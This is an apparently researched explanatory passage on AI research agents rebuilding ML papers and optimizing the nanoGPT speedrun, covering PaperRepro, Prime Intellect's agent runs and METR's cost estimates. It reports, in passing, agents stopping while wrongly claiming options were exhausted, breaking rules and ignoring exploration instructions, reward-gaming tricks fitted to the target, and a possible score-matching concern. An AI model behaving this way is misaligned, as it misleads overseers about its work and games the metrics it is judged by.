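In another test, o3-mini had to build on its own programs instead of the human record holders'. With all three hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program, it recovered about 60% of the second speedup. An agent that gets only part of one improvement working therefore has a worse starting point for the next.

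### Newer models

All four models date from early 2025, and later models do much better on related tests. In one of these, CORE-Bench, an agent must install a paper's code, run it and interpret the output. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, and that the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system also cut the speedrun's actual record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

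An expert's description can still help new models write faster programs, even when they can write correct ones without it. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), models write kernels, small programs that perform a particular calculation on a graphics chip, with or without an expert's guidance on the design. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote correct kernels for all 26 tasks both with and without guidance. Across all the models tested, guidance raised the share of kernels that were both correct and fast, at each of three speed thresholds.

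Rebuilding a whole paper is harder than running its code. OpenAI's PaperBench, released in 2025, tests whether AI agents can rebuild 20 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. An AI judge grades their work against a long list of requirements. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%, while machine learning PhDs scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours. *Paper2Code* (2025), which presents software for turning papers into programs, cites PaperBench as evidence that even people find it extremely hard to write a complete, working reproduction in one go.

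*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) applies a similar test across scientific disciplines. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average, but passed the 90% mark that counts as full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks. Average scores for all models ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% on computational materials science. These scores can't be compared directly with the 21% from PaperBench because the mix of subjects is different. A high partial score doesn't mean the result was reproduced, since a program with most of the parts in place may still not produce it, as the DAPO team found with its first version of DeepSeek's method.

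### Defining tacit knowledge by what reveals it

Li and colleagues, who borrowed Collins's terms for software that rebuilds papers, turned them into a formal definition. Rebuilding a paper takes a set of decisions, Φ, such as which loss function to use or how to rescale the data. The agent may have any of four collections of resources to decide with:

- R₀: the paper
- R₁: R₀, plus the papers it cites and their code
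- R₂: R₁, plus what happens when the agent runs its own program
- R₃: R₂, plus many similar papers, their code, and what happens when that code runs

Write R ⊢ φ if the agent can correctly settle decision φ using R, and R ⊬ φ if it can't. The paper's tacit knowledge is then

K = {φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}

A decision is relational if the agent can first settle it with R₁, somatic if it needs R₂, and collective if it needs R₃.

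Suppose a paper on forecasting electricity demand leaves out the rule its authors used to rescale the data. The decision about how to rescale is relational if the code of a cited paper contains the rule. It is somatic if the agent finds the rule only after seeing training fail on unscaled data, and collective if the agent has to compare dozens of forecasting programs to see what most of them do.

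This makes tacit knowledge measurable, at least in principle, but the amount measured depends on the agent. A stronger model can settle more decisions from the paper alone, so less of the missing knowledge counts as tacit for that model. A decision that the agent can't settle even with R₃ doesn't count as tacit, although it may be the one that prevents a reproduction.

### What PaperRepro recovers

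Li and colleagues' software, PaperRepro, uses these resources in order. It first selects the cited papers whose code is most relevant. It then identifies which parts of the new method can reuse that code, which need adapted code and which need new code. After that it runs the program and uses the errors and results to repair it. Finally, it consults rules collected by rebuilding 191 other papers. It keeps a rule only if the pattern recurs in more than half of a group of similar papers and improves results on a separate set of 30.

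They tested PaperRepro on 40 papers about recommendation systems, time series and networks of connected data. For each paper they compared the performance of the rebuilt program with that of the official one:

gap = |P_official − P_rebuilt| / max(P_official, P_rebuilt)

If the official program scores 0.80 and the rebuilt one scores 0.72, the gap is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. A rebuilt program that doesn't run scores 0, so the gap is 100%.

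PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for AutoReproduce, the best of five rival systems, and about 58% for *Paper2Code*'s software. All the systems used Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's gap ranged from 3.3% for long-term forecasting to 25.4% for anomaly detection.

Li and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
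| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without sorting code into reuse, adapt and write | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without the rules from similar papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and repairing the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running the program mattered most. But a program that crashes has a gap of 100%, so much of the effect could come from fixing ordinary programming errors that have nothing to do with the paper. The result is therefore weaker evidence than they suggest of how much somatic knowledge papers leave out.

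PaperRepro's lead over AutoReproduce in recommendation and time series depended on the rules from similar papers. Without them, it did slightly worse than AutoReproduce, which averaged 33.2% and 36.5% in the two fields. The first round of training produced basic rules, such as keeping all the data on the same device, and later rounds added training tricks and then broader advice on design. Other models also improved when Li and colleagues gave them the rules. Collins would probably call most of these rules relational, since somebody in the field could have written them down.

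PaperRepro also depended on other people's code. More than 70% of its first drafts in these two fields were copied or adapted from the code of cited papers. A paper with large gaps may therefore be easier to rebuild than a thorough one if only the first has closely related papers with public code.

During the repair step, PaperRepro has access to the score the paper reports and can keep changing its program until the numbers roughly agree, so it could reach the right score with the wrong method. Li and colleagues had three experts per task rate the programs, and PaperRepro averaged 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for AutoReproduce. These ratings make it less likely that PaperRepro was only matching the score.

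### Recovery or memory?

A model can do well on these tests by working out the missing details or by remembering the official code from its training text. It is hard to tell which a model has done, and the definition of tacit knowledge doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that has memorized a paper's code can settle every decision with R₀, so for that model the paper has no tacit knowledge.

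Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have seen the speedrun's public records. The models scored so low in 2025 that memory evidently didn't help much. But if a 2026 model did very well on the same 19 tasks, it would be hard to tell whether it had remembered the records or worked out the improvements itself.

The obvious remedy is to test the model on papers newer than it is. Li and colleagues say all 40 of their test papers were released after 2025. If that is exactly right, Claude Opus 4.5 can't have memorized the papers' code, because Anthropic released the model in November 2025. It may have known the cited papers very well, but it still had to work out how the new ones differed. This is fairly good evidence that software can recover at least some of what papers omit.

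*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tested several agents on rebuilding results within an hour on a single chip, and every agent did worse on more recent papers. The agents may have partly remembered the older papers, or the newer ones may have been harder, since papers on language models were among the hardest and are mostly recent. A better test for memory would compare papers on similar topics published just before and just after a model's training cutoff.

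The distinction matters little to an engineer who wants a working copy of a well-known method, but it matters a lot to a rival laboratory that has only the description of a new method and no public code that a model could have memorized.

### From small papers to large training runs

These tests mostly use experiments that fit on a few chips. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, and even the speedrun takes only minutes on eight chips. Training a large language model differs from these experiments in ways that make every collection beyond R₀ harder to use.

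R₁ and R₃ need other people's code and results, and few developers of very large models release their full training programs or logs. R₂ needs repeated runs. PaperRepro can restart a small recommendation system many times until it works, but a run the size of OPT-175B is too expensive to repeat that often. Small trial runs are only a partial substitute, because some problems, such as Moonshot's runaway attention scores, appear only at scale.

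Some teams have built large models from published recipes. Moonshot and SK Telecom, for example, used DeepSeek-V3's, but they also had its weights and configuration file, experienced engineers, and enough chips to test the parts they doubted. Their success shows that a good report is useful to a well-equipped expert team. An agent that can rebuild a recommendation system from a paper hasn't yet shown that it could build a large model from a report.

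## AI research agents: the records they use and the records they leave

A research agent is a language model with tools for editing programs, running experiments and reading the results, so it can work for days with little human help. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on reproducing improvements that people had already made. Several groups have since given agents the harder task of beating the best human result, often on the same speedrun. The software that runs an agent can save everything the agent tries, which makes a fuller record than most researchers leave.

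### Ten thousand runs on the optimizer track

The fullest public account of such a search is Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Prime Intellect trains models and builds tools for autonomous research, so it benefits from good results, but it released the agents' notes and the logs of about 10,000 runs.

For two weeks in the spring of 2026, it let two agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), use its idle chips. They competed on a newer track of the speedrun, where the goal is to reach a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps, regardless of how long each step takes. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedule, the starting weights and related settings. Most entries start from Muon.

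| Session | What the agents could build on | Claude Code's steps | Codex's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Public records and papers | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| First run, after a handoff | The same, and the other agent's advice | not listed | 3,205 |
| Novelty run | Only ideas that passed a check for novelty | no improvement | no improvement |
| Second run | Both agents' earlier work and the novelty ideas | 3,040 | 3,037 |
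| Third run | The same kind of material, and newer human records | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The human record was 2,990 steps, so Claude Code's final recipe was 2% better. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or spent too long on one method. Early on, they reminded the agents to keep beating each new record and not to stop once they were below 3,500 steps, as the original instructions had said.

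### Files as memory

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called context compaction, and the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out.

Prime Intellect therefore had the agents keep their knowledge in text files. AGENTS.md held the rules, goal.md the purpose, and plan.md the current state of the attempt. A permanent log called THREAD.md let a fresh copy of the agent resume after a compaction. Other files held run logs, ideas, notes on papers and tuning results.

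Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, a talk on the experiments, says that Codex wrote much more to these files than Claude Code did, even per hour of active work. This made Codex easier to recover and audit, but Prime Intellect thinks it also kept the agent documenting and extending whichever recipe it had settled on. Claude Code was idle for about a third of the time. It repeatedly wrote that it had exhausted its options and, against its instructions, waited for a user, although later sessions found plenty more to improve.

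During the first run, each agent wrote down its best directions for the other. Codex then improved by 91 steps but stayed 105 behind Claude Code, and its new recipe doesn't list either of the two Muon variants that Claude Code had been using. In the second run, each agent started with both agents' saved work. Codex's recipe then included one of those variants, and the agents finished three steps apart. This suggests that a complete working state is more useful to a successor than a page of advice, although Prime Intellect had also tidied its instructions between the runs, which may explain some of the difference.

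Agents overlooked some results because of file names or delayed commits. Claude Code reported that Codex had never repeated its novelty experiments with different random seeds. Codex had, but its file names ended in "_seed1234", and Claude Code had searched for names ending in "_s1". A separate monitoring agent reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps because Codex hadn't yet committed its 2,949-step result to the shared repository. An agent that relied on either report would have repeated finished work or started from the wrong recipe.

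### One idea, from source to experiment

Prime Intellect used the logs to trace how three variants of Muon reached the agents. NorMuon, a published variant, rescales the rows of each update matrix after Muon's Newton-Schulz iteration. MuonEq is similar but rescales before the iteration.

About 14.6 hours into the first run, Claude Code read the programs from the speedrun's two older tracks and listed four tricks worth borrowing, including NorMuon and a changing schedule for Muon's momentum. It tried the momentum schedule first because that would take less effort, and added NorMuon to a list of untested ideas, where it reached the top a few hours later. Claude Code postponed NorMuon again because the borrowed code depended on which way round each matrix was stored, then tested it and found a modest gain.

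Next, Claude Code started a subagent, a helper with its own context, to look for related ideas. The subagent found MuonEq among the contest's public submissions and described it as NorMuon's counterpart, applied before the iteration. MuonEq became part of the 3,100-step recipe. Codex also tested NorMuon but took another 74 hours to try MuonEq, although the two ideas are nearly the same.

The third variant, Contra-Muon, changes the update after the iteration. Neither agent reliably checked for new public submissions during a run, and Claude Code found Contra-Muon only by accident. It had stopped working, and when somebody restarted it, it fetched the latest submissions, which included Contra-Muon. The variant was an important part of the record and ended up in both agents' final recipes.

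People can also miss a new paper for weeks, but an agent could check a public repository every hour at almost no cost. Prime Intellect recommends building such a check into the loop.

### Taking the human records away

In the novelty run, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most new ideas fail for people too, as the speedrun's contestants found. The rule also barred the agents from tuning and combining existing methods, which was what they did best.

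Prime Intellect suspected that the agents had concentrated too much on other people's submissions. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, it ran 153 attempts with 18 models and no internet access. The agents got a program that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that something better existed. By then a human contestant had claimed 2,600 steps in a submission that was still open. The score was the share of that gap an agent closed:

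share = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after 8.7 days and closing 82% of the gap (564 of 690 steps). Opus 5 closed 54%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex in the spring, closed only 8%, though that run lasted little more than a day.

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Every successful ingredient resembled something already in the literature, and almost every model found the same ones. Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so these agents were still using human records from memory. The models had different training cutoffs, so a newer one may have seen methods that an older one had to work out.

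The ranking is rough because two runs of the same model under the same conditions typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so the published scores show each model's best attempt, not its average.

### Old failures, tested again

A failed experiment shows only that an idea didn't work in one recipe on one occasion. The spring agents often drew broader conclusions. They tested new optimizers without first retuning the learning rate, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down. Prime Intellect says the agents probably abandoned Shampoo and SOAP, two relatives of Muon, too soon in the first run. Both agents' final recipes use SOAP for some matrices.

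In August, the weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one run, or treated their own programming errors as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 discarded row normalization twice because of bugs in its scaling code. The stronger models repeated borderline tests and retested failed ideas whenever the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new best by retuning a setting it had already tuned under an earlier recipe. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous best after a new mechanism made them useless.

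Kimi K3 also repeated published research. It searched for Newton-Schulz coefficients that would bring the singular values closer to 1, and found some that brought them within 0.1% of 1 in a simulation. In training, these coefficients gave a slightly worse loss, 3.2890 compared with 3.2868. That difference could be noise, but Moonshot had already reported in 2025 that a more accurate iteration in Muon didn't give a better model.

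The agents' notes are therefore most useful when they record what else was in the recipe and how many times the test ran. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives access to 41 complete trajectories, including the agents' tool calls and notes, and readers can usually check both details there. Few of the human records described in earlier sections are as complete.

### Agent-credited records and other benchmarks

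On the original speedrun, four of the first 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person:

| Record | System | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better use of several chips, and gates on the skip connections |
| 60 | Locus (Intology) | A faster program for calculating the loss |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient memory access |
| 72 | Station (Dualverse AI) | A higher minimum learning rate and shorter texts early in training |

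METR classed all four as imported or adapted, and none as deep. But recent human records are mostly modest too, and four cases are too few to show a difference. Station also found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that contestants had missed for months. The developers of these systems benefit from the publicity, and they didn't disclose how much computing they used, how many attempts failed or how much the human partner steered the work. Later agent entries, such as the one from Recursive, have the same limitation.

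In *NanoGPT-Bench*, Intology gave Codex, Claude Code and an agent called Autoresearch about 2.7 days each on eight chips, without internet access, to repeat five months of human progress on the speedrun. They recovered 9.3% of it. The agents spent most of their compute tuning settings. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often but usually avoided implementing them. Intology develops a competing agent, so it has a reason to make ordinary coding agents look bad, but Prime Intellect saw much the same habits in the spring. The 9.3% isn't comparable with Fable 5's 82%, which comes from a different track, a newer model and a run more than three times as long.

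Autoresearch is Andrej Karpathy's small public program for this kind of search. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide*, a person writes the research instructions in one file, and the agent may edit only the training program. A third file, which defines the data and the test, stays the same so that experiments are comparable. Each experiment trains for five minutes. Autoresearch has sped up Karpathy's nanochat, but that is far from evidence that the changes would help a large commercial model. A five-minute test also favours changes that lower the loss quickly.

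A broader test, *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), gives an agent one of ten research programs and four hours on a chip to improve the training algorithm. Agents succeed only sometimes, and the outcome depends heavily on how much reasoning they are allowed to do.

### What a one percent gain costs

In the July study for which it interviewed two speedrun contestants, METR also estimated the cost of their improvements. The contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and arrived at 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

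A technique taken from a paper took about two hours of work for each 1% of improvement, and an invention took about eight times as long. The two hours don't include the work that went into the paper.

METR used the $2,500 to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. If g(x) is the agent's percentage gain after spending x dollars, the horizon is the x at which

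g(x) = x / 2,500

Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $500, then slows down and reaches a total gain of 1.3% after spending $3,250. A person would also gain 1.3% for $3,250, so the agent's horizon is $3,250. The agent gains more than a person would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from record 78. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

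The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and would have accepted those responsible for 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by examining the timings in its own logs. He would have rejected tricks fitted too closely to the target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was almost low enough. He described most of the work as tinkering with settings.

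The horizons depend heavily on how much humans spend to get a 1% gain. If it costs them $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR argues that cheaper experiments wouldn't change the result much, because the agents had largely stopped finding improvements. This seems right for those models, but Fable 5 was still making progress after a week on the optimizer track, so the estimate may already be out of date.

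### Open-ended research

All these contests give the agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a number. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked the papers' authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission.

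The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ones, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never returned to them, though it had 110 hours left.

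Memory was part of the problem. Both agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore, then ignored them later in the run, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute partly to context compaction. A software bug also forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and after each one a new session resumed from the project files and a short summary. The two papers were about equally bad, so the restarts probably weren't the main cause, although two runs are too few to establish much. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and played no better after 30 games.

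The study's leaders disclose that the graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and that some of the leaders themselves are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. AI laboratories report larger effects from using agents in their own work, but these figures are self-reported. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks in training a smaller model.

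### Do agents add anything?

This evidence could mean that agents only recombine what people have published. In the third run, the monitoring agent listed both agents' changes as additions to a human contestant's submission. In an older METR test that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that contestants had made after that record. The novelty run and the August runs produced no new method.

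The other reading is that agents already contribute. Nobody had published a 2,930-step recipe before Claude Code produced one, and part of the gain came from removing components that turned out to be harmful. Human contestants also rely on recombination. Imports and adaptations account for most of the original speedrun's 31-fold gain, and OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, about a training contest the company ran, reports that some of the strongest entries came from carefully tuning existing components. One entry combined two or three earlier winners.

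The second reading fits the results better, as long as "contribute" means improving a recipe rather than inventing a method. That kind of contribution depends on a supply of fresh ideas, so agents like these would have less to combine if people published less. The agents' recipe came largely from submissions a few weeks old, and after their best result in May, the claimed human record fell about 330 steps below it. The contestants may also have had help from AI, which would blur the comparison.

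### Copying notes from one agent to another

When a researcher resigns, the laboratory keeps the files but loses the person's skill. An AI agent can't be hired away by a rival, and after its session ends, the laboratory can start a new copy of the model with the same trained abilities. The new copy lacks only what the old one learned during the session, and much of that is in the files. The laboratory can copy those files in seconds and give them to a hundred new agents at once.

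Agents also reduce the file drawer problem, because their software logs each run whether it succeeds or not. Some groups have begun to release these logs. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically tests ideas proposed by language models, and its developers published the history of those tests.

Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. If one agent records that SOAP doesn't work, every agent that inherits the note may skip SOAP. A copy of the same model tends to share the blind spots that led to the error, while a new hire who trained elsewhere is more likely to doubt the old team's conclusions. The strongest models in August partly avoided this problem by retesting old failures, which took computing time.

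Agents that write to the same files can also confuse one another. In one August run, an agent noticed that its program had changed unexpectedly and suspected its subagents. It later told them to analyze only and not edit anything.

Outsiders benefit only if the owner releases the notes. Prime Intellect did, but a company that withholds its training recipes will probably withhold its agents' notes too. Notes from small experiments also don't establish whether a result holds for much larger models. A company couldn't determine from 10,000 runs of a model with 124 million parameters whether Contra-Muon helps a trillion-parameter model.
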